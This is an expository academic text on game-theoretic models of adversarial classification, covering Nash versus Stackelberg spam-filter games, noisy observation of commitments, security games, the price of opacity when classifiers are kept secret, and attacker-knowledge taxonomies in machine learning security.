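In the Nash game, the learner takes the altered mail $\dot D^*$ as given, whereas a Stackelberg learner allows for how the mail changes with w. The simplest attacker wants only low scores, and its best reply to w* shifts every message by $-w^*/\rho_A$. A learner considering other weights w expects this attacker to lower scores by $w^\top w^*/\rho_A$ in the Nash game and by $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$ in the Stackelberg game. If the learner makes all its weights 1% larger, it expects the attack to lower scores by 1% more in the Nash game and by about 2% more in the Stackelberg game, so the Stackelberg learner has a stronger reason to keep its weights small.

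Brückner and Scheffer say that a learner should play its Nash strategy if the attacker is rational and plays its own Nash strategy, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the model before it acts. If any of these conditions fails, they warn, the learner has no guarantee, and playing its Nash strategy may be a mistake. The 2012 paper adds that both players must know both cost functions and all available actions.

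| | Nash | Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees of the model | Nothing | Everything |
| What a rational attacker does | Predicts the model and best-responds to the prediction | Best-responds to the model |
| What the attacker must know about the learner's costs | Enough to predict the model | Nothing |
| What can go wrong with several solutions | The players aim at different equilibria | The attacker breaks a tie against the learner |

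An attacker who cannot see the model must therefore do more reasoning. The equilibrium must also be unique, because if the learner and the attacker follow different equilibria, both may do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues derive conditions on the losses and penalties that guarantee uniqueness. Two of them had earlier stated a theorem to this effect, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof.

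They consider it pessimistic in most cases to assume a fully informed attacker, since mail providers and credit card companies do not publish complete descriptions of their defences. But they recommend the Stackelberg model when the attacker can learn about the filter before acting, and a repeated simultaneous game when the learner can retrain on every attack. In their 2011 experiments, the Nash and Stackelberg filters performed about equally well on archived mail, so the results did not settle which model to use.

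In the two-filter game, the only Nash condition the provider needs is that the spammer sees nothing. B is then the better filter even if the spammer is careless or expects something else.

### A noisy view of the filter

Suppose the spammer sees a signal that identifies the filter correctly 95% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in such a signal eliminates the advantage the provider would get from moving first.

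If the spammer is certain that the provider runs A, it treats a signal of B as an error and sends plain spam. The provider can then switch to B without changing the spam, which lowers its loss from 3 to 2. Running A for certain therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium. If the spammer is certain that the provider runs B, it sends disguised spam after either signal, and B is the provider's best choice. The only equilibrium without randomisation is therefore the one from the simultaneous game, where the provider's loss is 5. The same argument applies if the signal is right 99.9% of the time.

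Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

In the two-filter game with a 5% error, the provider in this equilibrium runs A with probability 380/381. The spammer prefers plain spam when A is more than 20 times as likely as B. Before the signal arrives, the odds are 380 to 1 in favour of A. A signal of A raises them to 7,220 to 1, and the spammer sends plain spam. A signal of B is 19 times as likely under B as under A, so it lowers the odds to exactly 20 to 1 and leaves the spammer indifferent. The spammer then sends plain spam with probability 0.6. The provider's average losses are

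$$\text{A: } 0.95\times 3+0.05\,(0.6\times 3+0.4\times 10)=3.14,$$

$$\text{B: } 0.05\times 2+0.95\,(0.6\times 2+0.4\times 5)=3.14.$$

Since the two losses are equal, the provider has no reason to change its probabilities, and neither does the spammer. Noise raises the provider's loss by only 0.14 compared with a perfectly visible filter A. With an error rate of ε, the loss is 3 + 7ε/(3 − 10ε), which is 3.02 at 1% and approaches 3 as ε approaches zero. If the error rate is between 20% and 50%, this equilibrium no longer exists and the provider returns to B, with a loss of 5.

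About 95% of the B signals in this equilibrium are false alarms. The provider runs B just often enough that the spammer cannot dismiss every B signal. The spammer's occasional disguised spam keeps the provider from running B more often.

The reply doesn't rule out the equilibrium with a loss of 5, or a third one in which the provider runs A about half the time and loses 4.88. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory study, tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of different quality and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except for special combinations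 of payoffs, at least one of the outcomes without noise survives when the noise is small.

The kind of noise matters too. Suppose the spammer sometimes mistakes B for A but never mistakes A for B. A signal of B then proves that the provider chose B, so even a spammer who expects A will respond to it with disguised spam. If the provider switches to B and the spammer mistakes it for A 5% of the time, the provider's expected loss is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.85, so it stays with A. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) studies two firms that choose their output in turn, where the second firm's signal always falls within a limited range around the first firm's true output. The first firm keeps an advantage if the range is narrow enough.

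Looking at the model may also cost the attacker something. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost gives both sides the payoffs they would have if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who is sure of what it will see does not pay to look, so the leader can change its action without being seen. The two-filter game again has a mixed equilibrium that avoids this. If looking costs the spammer 0.05, the provider runs A 97.5% of the time, and the spammer looks one time in three and otherwise sends plain spam. The provider loses 3, the same as if the spammer always looked. Such an equilibrium exists for any cost up to about 0.095. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise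 signal.

*The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment also regains its value if the players make mistakes, as in quantal response, instead of being fully rational. This may be because a follower who makes mistakes sometimes looks at the leader's move without a good reason to.

### Guards who need not know whether anyone is watching

An airport's guards seldom know whether an attacker has studied their patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives conditions under which the defender can use the same strategy either way. The conditions are that the attacker attacks only one target and that a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group.

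The first half of their proof concerns an attacker who sees nothing. The earlier example had one guard and two targets, which we can call a bank, worth 3 to the attacker, and a shop, worth 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards the bank with probability 3/4, as before. The attacker picks each target half the time, so the guard is equally useful at both.

If the defender instead lost exactly what the attacker gains, their interests would be directly opposed. Guarding the bank against an attack would then save 3, and guarding the shop would save 1. The attacker would have to choose the bank with probability 1/4 and the shop with probability 3/4 to keep the guard equally useful at both, but the defender's probabilities would stay the same. A similar rescaling of the attacker's probabilities works in every security game, because a guard always helps the defender and hurts an attacker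 who chooses that target. The defender's Nash strategies are therefore exactly the ones that minimise the attacker's highest possible gain. So if there are several equilibria, the defender can't pick the wrong one, because any of its Nash strategies is a best reply to any of the attacker's.

The second half of the proof shows that a Stackelberg strategy minimises this gain too. If one did not, the defender could start from a strategy that does and remove just enough protection from the attacker's favourite targets under the supposed Stackelberg strategy to keep them the favourites. Those targets would still have more protection than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy, so the defender would lose less, and that strategy would not have been optimal. This step requires the defender to be able to reduce protection at some targets without changing the others, which is why guards must be able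 to protect part of a group.

The defender's strategy is the same whether the attacker sees the defender's probabilities or sees nothing, but its loss may differ. In the example, the defender loses 0.25 on average to an attacker who sees the probabilities and breaks the tie in the defender's favour. An attacker who sees nothing picks each target half the time in equilibrium, and the defender then loses 0.5 on average, which it can't reduce by guarding differently.

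The two-filter game is a security game that violates the condition, because the provider cannot protect one target without the other. The targets are plain and disguised spam. Filter B protects both, and filter A protects neither. Suppose the provider acquires a filter C that treats plain spam like A and disguised spam like B. (The condition also requires a filter that does the reverse, but the provider would never use it.) The provider's best visible commitment is now to run B and C half the time each. The spammer then gains 3 from either kind of spam, and the provider loses 2.5 if the spammer sends plain spam. If the spammer sees nothing, it sends disguised spam in equilibrium. The provider loses 5 against disguised spam with either B or C, so it still has no reason to change the mixture.

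The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each checkpoint or dog team protects one target, but not for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours and can't protect the outward flight alone. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When guards had to protect fixed groups of targets and the attacker struck once, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once there were enough groups. When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, it failed to be one in many games.

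One of their examples shows why it matters that the attacker can make several attacks at once. A single guard protects three targets against two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked, or 10 if the guard is there. An attack on either of the others loses the defender 3, or nothing if the guard is there. If the attacker is watching, the defender guards the first target two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and loses 5 on average. If the attacker is not watching, guarding the first target does not deter an attack and saves only 1, so the guard divides its time equally between the other two. The attacker then always strikes the first target and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

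For games where the Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker sees the defender's probabilities with some known chance and otherwise sees nothing. Any strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that chance is. In the original two-filter game, the chance does matter. If a spammer who can't see the filter expects A, switching to B raises the provider's payoff by 1 when the spammer doesn't see the switch and lowers it by 2 when the spammer does, so A is an equilibrium if the spammer sees the filter at least a third of the time. By the same reasoning, B is an equilibrium if the spammer sees it at most five-sevenths of the time. Between one-third and five-sevenths, both are equilibria, and the provider's best choice depends on what spammers expect. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*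 (Conitzer, 2016) considers another intermediate case, where the attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

### Judging a random strategy from a few observations

An attacker can't observe the defender's probabilities directly and must estimate them from what it sees. Watching a checkpoint for 20 days, for example, gives it 20 draws from the defender's strategy. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about that strategy, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation and then attacks the target that looks best. If the attacker initially favors none of the n possible assignments of guards and sees one of them o times in τ observations, it estimates that assignment's probability as (o + 1)/(τ + n).

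More observations do not always help the attacker, even when its interests and the defender's are exactly opposed. In one example, a single guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker who makes one observation strikes whichever target it saw unguarded, and the defender loses at least 0.497 on average. After two observations, the attacker may have seen each target guarded once. It then considers them equally well protected and attacks the more valuable one. The defender therefore guards that target more often, about 61% of the time, and its average loss falls to 0.469.

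This advantage depends on knowing exactly how many observations the attacker makes. The strategy designed for two observations loses 0.52 if the attacker makes only one, and 0.60 if the attacker knows the true probabilities. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy never loses more than 0.4975. An and colleagues still found significant gains in their experiments from allowing for limited surveillance, including when the defender was uncertain how many observations the attacker would make.

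Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask how much a defender gives up by ignoring the issue and planning for a fully informed attacker. They consider security games with exactly opposed interests and payoffs between −1 and 1. If there are m guards who can each protect up to d targets, and the attacker makes k observations, the defender gives up at most

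$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}}+\frac{2}{mdk+1}.$$

The proof relies on the fact that a defender can gain from an attacker's ignorance only if the attacker underestimates the protection at the target it chooses. In k observations the attacker sees at most mdk different targets under guard, so at least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets looks unguarded, and the attacker never needs to consider anything less valuable. Because this limits the number of targets to consider, their observed frequencies are all likely to be close to the true probabilities, and the bound doesn't depend on the total number of targets.

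The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of surveillance. With ten guards who each protect one target, the defender gives up at most 0.19 if the attacker makes 1,000 observations, but the bound for 100 observations is 0.53, a quarter of the payoff range. Blum and colleagues also prove that the loss can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the number of observations k, so a better proof could not improve the bound much for large k.

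Blum and colleagues call the assumption of exactly opposed interests mild because several deployed systems use it, but Korzhyk and colleagues had written three years earlier that deployed security games did not. The result depends on this assumption. Blum and colleagues give a game without it in which the defender gives up almost 1/2 even if the attacker makes many observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) uses essentially the same example to show that commitment can lose all its value. In another of its examples, where interests are exactly opposed, the leader gains from the follower's limited view, but the gain shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

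The two-filter game shows how this failure happens. A provider that runs A with probability 20/21 leaves a fully informed spammer indifferent and hopes to lose only 2.95. But a spammer that watches 20 times and treats the observed frequencies as the true ones will send disguised spam if it sees B even once, because it then estimates the probability of A at 95% or less, below 20/21. The chance of this is 62%, and the provider loses 7.2 on average. Even after thousands of observations, the estimate falls below 20/21 about half the time, and the average loss is about 6.4. A provider that always runs A loses only 3 once the spammer has made a single observation.

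Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study this advantage of predictable strategies in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* They define the inferability gap as the difference between the leader's payoff with a fully informed follower and its payoff with one who infers the strategy from past actions. For several kinds of follower, they prove upper bounds on the gap that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ after k observations and are smaller when the leader's strategy is less random. If the leader always takes the same action, the gap is zero after one observation.

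Their example is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian at the roadside. The car's payoff is 2 if it drives on while the pedestrian waits, −8 if it drives on and the pedestrian crosses, and 0 if it stops. The pedestrian prefers to wait if the car stops more than half the time. If the pedestrian knows the car's stopping probability, the car should therefore stop just over half the time, for an average payoff of about 1. But a pedestrian who has seen the car only once will cross if it drove on that time, which it does about half the time. The car's average payoff at the second meeting is then −1.5, worse than the 0 it would get by always stopping.

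Karabag and colleagues also had people interact with a car in a driving simulator. The car's less random strategies did better, although they would have been worse against a fully informed pedestrian. The car and the pedestrian both want to avoid an accident, so the car benefits from being understood. Similarly, a mail provider with filter A wants the spammer to know that disguising spam isn't worth the effort.

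Attackers can also see more than these models assume. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that most of them, including those in deployed systems, assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but cannot see where the guards are on the day. If a spammer can tell which filter is running before it sends each message, it sends plain spam to A and disguised spam to B. The mixture then loses 3.10 instead of 2.95, and the provider would do better to run A all the time.

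## Hidden classifiers that people try to guess

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret so that borrowers cannot tailor their applications to them, but borrowers try to work out the rules anyway. In Germany, one project asked the public to donate data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score. Borrowers who rely on such data know less than the spammer who gets a noisy signal of the filter, because they have to estimate the whole rule from other people's results, and the lender does not know what they have concluded.

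In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) ask whether a lender gains from this secrecy. The lender uses a classifier designed for people who know it, such as that of Hardt and colleagues, but doesn't publish it, hoping that people's guesses will be close enough for the design to work. They define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error when people must guess the classifier minus its error when the classifier is published.

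Let h(x) be the correct decision for a person with true features x, f the lender's classifier, and $\hat f$ the classifier that people believe the lender uses. Write $\Delta_f(x)$ for the features that this person presents as a best response to f. Then

$$\text{price}=\Pr\big[f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\neq h(x)\big]-\Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x))\neq h(x)\big].$$

The lender judges people by f in both terms, which differ only in how people respond. If the price is positive, the lender does better by publishing f.

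### Who loses from a wrong guess

The enlargement set E contains everyone whose outcome changes because they reply to the guess instead of the real classifier:

$$E=\{x:\ f(\Delta_f(x))\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\}.$$

It can be much larger than the set of features on which f and $\hat f$ disagree. People who change their features stop as soon as they think they will be accepted, so they gather at the boundary of $\hat f$, where a small disagreement matters most.

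Everyone in E loses, because a wrong guess about the classifier f can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. If a person would be rejected even when they know f, then no features that f accepts are worth the cost of reaching them, and a wrong belief about f does not lower that cost.

Some of the people in E are qualified, and rejecting them adds to the lender's errors. Others are unqualified and would have got in under the published classifier, so rejecting them removes errors. If $E^-$ is the unqualified part,

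$$\text{price}=\Pr[E]-2\Pr[E^-].$$

The lender already makes a mistake about everyone in $E^-$ when it publishes, so $\Pr[E^-]$ is at most the published classifier's error. The price of opacity must therefore be positive if $\Pr[E]$ is more than twice that error. For example, if the published classifier is wrong about 5% of people, the price is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10%. It can also be positive when $E$ is smaller, if most of the people in it are qualified. A lender can't check the condition in advance because $E$ depends on what people believe.

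### A cutoff of 2

Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, people with scores of 0 or more are qualified, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 2, exactly the qualified people can reach it, and the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the lender hides its cutoff of 2 and people believe it is 1.9. Those with scores from −0.1 to 1.9 raise them only to 1.9. Those between 1.9 and 2 already expect to be accepted, so they do nothing. The lender rejects everyone who started below 2, including qualified people who make up about 48% of the population. Yet the real and imagined cutoffs classify only 0.6% of the original scores differently.

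If people believe the cutoff is 2.1, the damage is much smaller. Qualified people with scores from 0 to 0.1, about 4% of the population, think they can't reach it and give up. Everyone else who is qualified gets in, although many do slightly more than they need to.

Better guesses may not help much. If half the people believe the cutoff is 1.9 and half believe it is 2.1, the lender is wrong about 26% of the population. With beliefs of 1.99 and 2.01, it is still wrong about 24%, because a person who misses by 0.01 fails just like one who misses by 0.1. A margin for error would help. If the people who believe the cutoff is 1.9 spend up to 0.2 more than seems necessary, the lender accepts all the qualified ones except the 0.6% who think they don't need to move at all.

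Ghalme and colleagues simulated almost the same case. The lender learned its cutoff from 4,000 examples, and each person estimated it from a separate sample of 4 to 4,096 people whose outcomes they could see. The price was about 0.5 for the smallest samples and levelled off at about 0.3 once people had around 100 observations. By then, their estimates classified almost everyone the same way as the real classifier. One would expect a price of 0.3 if about three people in five aimed slightly too low. In a related simulation, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and 0 in the others, which also suggests that the direction of the error matters more than its size.

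Only the rejection of qualified people adds errors in this kind of example, so the price can be at most 0.5 in their formal set-up, where half of the population is qualified. They also say that it can come arbitrarily close to 1, but that would require almost everyone to be qualified.

### Simulated borrowers on Prosper

For a more realistic test, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending website. They described each request by six features that a borrower might change, such as the amount requested, the use of bank cards and the number of credit inquiries. An ordinary linear classifier correctly classified about 84% of the unaltered requests. Hardt and colleagues' classifier was nearly as accurate when simulated borrowers knew the classifier and altered their requests in response.

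When the borrowers had to estimate the classifier from a few examples, its error rose by about 9 percentage points, to the same level as if nobody had responded to it. A robust classifier sets a higher bar on the assumption that qualified people will change their features to meet it, so it rejects many of them if they make the wrong changes. With 4,096 examples per borrower, far more than a real applicant is likely to have, the error was still about 4 points higher than with full knowledge of the classifier. With 128 examples, some borrowers changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

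Secrecy's effect on the lender's total error is a net figure, so it hides some of the harm. When borrowers had few observations, roughly half of the qualified borrowers who would have got a loan under a published rule did not get one under a secret rule. Total error rose by much less because secrecy also kept out unqualified borrowers.

In further runs, the borrowers allowed for mistakes by putting in slightly more effort than their best response required. Even so, closing the gap took about 1,000 observations and extra effort equal to 10% of the most a borrower would ever put in.

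The experiment used real loan requests but simulated the borrowers' responses. Each simulated borrower fitted a standard classifier to the available examples and trusted it completely. The labels were Prosper's own credit grades, not records of who repaid. The experiment therefore shows how a robust classifier can fail when people guess it this way, but it does not measure how much secrecy would hurt an actual lender.

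### When secrecy lowers the error

The price is negative when the published classifier would let in many unqualified people and secrecy keeps them out. This table uses the same scores as before, with different cutoffs.

| Real cutoff | Cutoff that people believe | Error if published | Error if hidden | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0% | 47.7% | +47.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 |
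| 1 | 0.9 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 47.7% | 0% | −47.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 47.7% | 47.1% | −0.6 |

A cutoff of 0 ignores manipulation. If the lender publishes it, everyone with a score of −2 or more gets a loan. If the lender hides it and people think it is −0.1, unqualified people raise their scores only to −0.1, and the lender makes no mistakes. Qualified people don't have to do anything, so this is better for them than a published cutoff of 2. But if people guess slightly too high, almost all of the unqualified people who would get a loan under a published cutoff of 0 still get one.

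Ghalme and colleagues ran simulations with scores drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, and the price of opacity stayed clearly negative even as people's estimates of the classifier improved. They also point out that a lender can sometimes do better with a secret classifier that ignores manipulation than with the best published one.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people with 1.9 or more are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 1 to be sure of getting in. The best cutoff to publish is 2, the highest available, but it lets in everyone with a score above 1, so the lender is wrong about 45% of people. Suppose instead that the lender hides this cutoff, and people think it is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%. Once at 1.8 or above, people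 will raise their score by at most another 0.1 for the remaining 10% chance. That is enough for qualified people to reach 2 but not for unqualified people, so the lender makes no mistakes.

In all these cases, the lender needs to know how people's beliefs are wrong. For the normal distribution in the table, a hidden cutoff of 0 is perfect if people always guess 0.1 too low, and a hidden cutoff of 1.9 is perfect if they always guess 0.1 too high. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a lender who knows how people's guesses depend on its classifier can learn a nearly optimal classifier from examples, much as it can when it publishes the classifier and so already knows what people believe.

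### Replying to last year's rule

Applicants often know the old rules better than the current one, since universities, for example, may publish past admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a learner who judges one person at a time and may change the classifier after each. People can't see the current classifier, so they reply to a weighted average of the earlier ones:

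$$\tilde h_t=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{t-1}}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-2}\gamma^\tau h_{t-1-\tau}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the classifier in round t, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember past classifiers. When γ is close to 0, people respond to the previous classifier, and when γ is close to 1, they give all past classifiers about equal weight. Each person can change their features only in certain ways and picks the features that score highest under this weighted average of classifiers.

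Shao and colleagues count the learner's mistakes in the worst case, assuming that one classifier on the learner's list would make no mistakes if people responded to it. In the usual model, the learner publishes each classifier, and people who cannot get accepted leave their features unchanged. The best deterministic method then makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k_{out}\,d$. Here $k_{out}$ is the largest number of feature sets that any one person can reach, and $d$, the Littlestone dimension, measures how hard it is to learn the right classifier from the list without manipulation.

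When people reply to the average, Shao and colleagues give a method whose mistakes grow by a factor of at most about

$$\frac{k_{in}}{1-\gamma},$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here $k_{in}$ is the largest number of different starting features that can lead to the same final ones. A learner with a short list of classifiers can do better, because another of their methods makes at most about as many mistakes as there are classifiers on the list. They also prove that no deterministic method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − γ) in some problems with long lists, or the factor $k_{in}$ in some problems where γ is close to 0. They do not prove that both can be unavoidable at once.

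The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from people's memory of rules that the learner has dropped. Suppose a university has long required an exam in Latin and switches to one in statistics, and each qualified applicant can take either exam but not both. With γ = 0.9, the old rule outweighs the new one in the average until seven applicants have applied under the new rule. All seven take Latin, and the university rejects them even though they are qualified and its new rule is right. With γ = 0.99, this happens to 69 applicants. The method of Shao and colleagues changes the classifier less often to give people's beliefs time to adjust. At γ = 0.9, it waits for 12 mistakes before each change.

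The factor $k_{in}$ arises because a person with no chance of getting in is indifferent between all the features within reach, and may move anyway. If such people left their features alone, the learner would see the true features of everyone it rejects and could learn from its mistakes. But suppose three kinds of applicant can all present the same fourth set of features, only one of the three is qualified, and the learner currently rejects everyone. If the qualified applicant moves to the fourth set, the learner finds out that it made a mistake but not which kind of applicant it should have accepted.

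This can happen with a published classifier too, so the factor $k_{in}$ is not due only to secrecy. Secrecy makes this more likely, because a slightly wrong estimate of the classifier gives people a reason to prefer one rejected option to another.

People who experiment can cause the learner to make more mistakes. Shao and colleagues describe a problem with only two classifiers, where the learner makes no mistakes with the right one if people always choose their best response to it. But the people in this problem follow standard learning rules that sometimes have them try the second-best option. They do so less and less often, but still often enough that the learner's mistakes grow without limit.

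All of these results are for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses who applies and when. They show that hiding a classifier can multiply the learner's mistakes, but an ordinary stream of applicants might cause far fewer.

### Revealing part of the classifier

A lender can also reveal part of its rule, for example by saying which features it ignores. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, everyone starts with the same beliefs about which classifier the lender uses. The lender then announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one. People rule out all classifiers outside the set, keep the relative odds of those in it, and choose the features that maximize their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features.

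In one of their examples, half the applicants score 0 and are unqualified, and the other half score 0.4 and are qualified. Applicants gain 1 from getting in and lose 0.1 for each 0.1 they add to their score. The real cutoff is 0.5, but applicants initially believe there is a 20% chance that it is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

| What the lender reveals | Unqualified applicant (0) | Qualified applicant (0.4) | Lender's error |
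|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 0.5 | Moves to 0.5, gets in | Moves to 0.5, gets in | 50% |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7, gets in | Moves to 0.7, gets in | 50% |
| The cutoff is 0.1 or 0.5 | Moves to 0.1, fails | Moves to 0.5, gets in | 0% |

After the partial announcement, people believe there is a two-thirds chance that the cutoff is 0.1. For the unqualified applicant, moving to 0.1 is worth 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, while moving to 0.5 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The qualified applicant is already above 0.1 and can guarantee acceptance by giving up 0.1 in payoff. The announcement works because it leads unqualified people to move to 0.1, which is easier to reach but below the true cutoff.

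If people consider every cutoff in a range equally likely, a vague announcement can stop manipulation. When the range is at least 1 wide, each small rise in the score costs at least as much as the extra chance of acceptance is worth, so nobody raises their score. If the range is narrower, everyone who responds aims for the top of it. Suppose people with scores of 1 or more are qualified, but the lender's cutoff is 1.5. If the lender published that cutoff, everyone who started above 0.5 would get in. If it says only that the cutoff is between 1.3 and 2, people aim for 2, and only qualified people find that worthwhile. The lender could get the same result by adopting and publishing a cutoff of 2, so the vague announcement is useful mainly when the lender cannot change its rule.

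Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs. When people consider all the cutoffs on a list equally likely, Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the list's length. In either case, the lender has to know people's beliefs. The model also assumes that people never ask why the lender chose its announcement. An applicant who suspected that 0.1 was a decoy would aim for 0.5, and so might one who had seen others fail at 0.1.

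### Groups with unequal information

Two groups with the same scores can have very different rejection rates under a hidden cutoff. Suppose the real cutoff is 2, as in the first example, and one group believes it is 1.9 while the other believes it is 2.1. The lender rejects 95% of the qualified people in the first group and 8% in the second, although both beliefs are off by 0.1.

People's beliefs about a hidden classifier often depend on whom they know. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this on Prosper's old social network, with borrowers learning from the results of friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan with her real features, but nearly all of her contacts had been denied, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Another borrower could have qualified with reasonable changes but had too few contacts to find out.

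*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) focuses on people's unequal knowledge of the learner's rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the learner gives people scores instead of yes-or-no decisions and doesn't reveal the rule. People see examples of features and scores, perhaps only from others like themselves, and the resulting differences in knowledge can lead to unfair outcomes between groups.

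People can respond wrongly to a classifier even when it is published. Podimata describes 2024 work by Ebrahimi and colleagues on people who see the classifier but misjudge how much weight it gives each feature. Some overshoot the boundary and others fall short of it, much like people who have to guess the classifier.

### Attackers among the applicants

Most of these losses come from qualified people who guess the classifier wrong. An attacker who guesses wrong usually helps the learner. A fraudster who believes the cutoff is 1.9 when it is 2 fails to get a loan, which is what the lender wants.

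The argument that everyone in the enlargement set loses also applies to fraudsters. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of it for score cutoffs at or above the level at which people are qualified. Publishing such a cutoff minimises the number of qualified people who fail, and revealing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than publishing does. If every follower is an attacker, everyone in the enlargement set is an attacker whom the published classifier would have let through, so the price of opacity cannot be positive. For the same reason, the delay in Shao and colleagues' model is harmless when the person using an outdated rule is an attacker.

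This assumes that attackers never put more into getting accepted than acceptance is worth to them, and that the learner cares only about who gets through. In the two-filter game, where some kinds of spam do more damage than others, hiding the filter hurts the provider even though every follower is a spammer.

Most real systems face both honest people and attackers, and whether secrecy helps depends largely on how many of the honest people have to adapt to the classifier. Someone writing to a friend doesn't think about the spam filter, so hiding it from them does no harm, but a company whose newsletter looks like spam needs to know what the filter will accept. If only attackers adapt, as in the model of Dong and colleagues, hiding a given classifier can't add to its errors.

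Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, including 300 honest people who must adjust their applications to be approved and 50 fraudsters who would be approved if they knew the rule. If secrecy causes 20% of each group to be rejected, the lender wrongly rejects 60 honest people and stops 10 fraudsters. It makes 50 more mistakes than with a published rule, and secrecy is worthwhile only if a successful fraud costs the lender more than six times as much as turning away an honest applicant.

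But the two groups probably won't miss equally often. An honest person may apply once, while a fraudster can send many test applications and build a close copy of the classifier from the results. If only 4% of the fraudsters miss, secrecy stops 2 of them and still turns away 60 honest people. For secrecy to break even, a fraud would have to cost 30 times as much as turning away an honest person.

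## Why security evaluations assume that the attacker knows the model

Security engineers try not to depend on the attacker's ignorance, because a determined fraudster can work out a hidden classifier. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything but the key. The general form of this argument, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except a small, replaceable secret.

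In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker cannot see the model. A defender may keep a secret, such as a key or a fresh random draw, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A network's parameters meet neither condition well, because replacing them requires retraining and the network's outputs reveal information about them.

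### What an attacker can know

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a spam filter, for example, the learning algorithm is the method that sets the parameters, such as the weight given to each word.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
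|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), substitute data | Similar data | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), substitute algorithm | Similar data | Known | Guessed | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Similar data | Partly known | Guessed | Estimated |

A grey-box attacker collects data similar to the learner's, trains a substitute model on them and prepares attacks against the substitute. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something about the system. Someone who wants to evade a malware detector must at least know whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour, because adding code that never runs doesn't affect a detector that examines only behaviour.

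An attacker's knowledge also depends on which of the model's outputs they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final answer. A spammer who sees a message's spam score fall from 0.9 to 0.8 knows that the last change helped, while one who sees only whether the message arrived learns much less from the same test.

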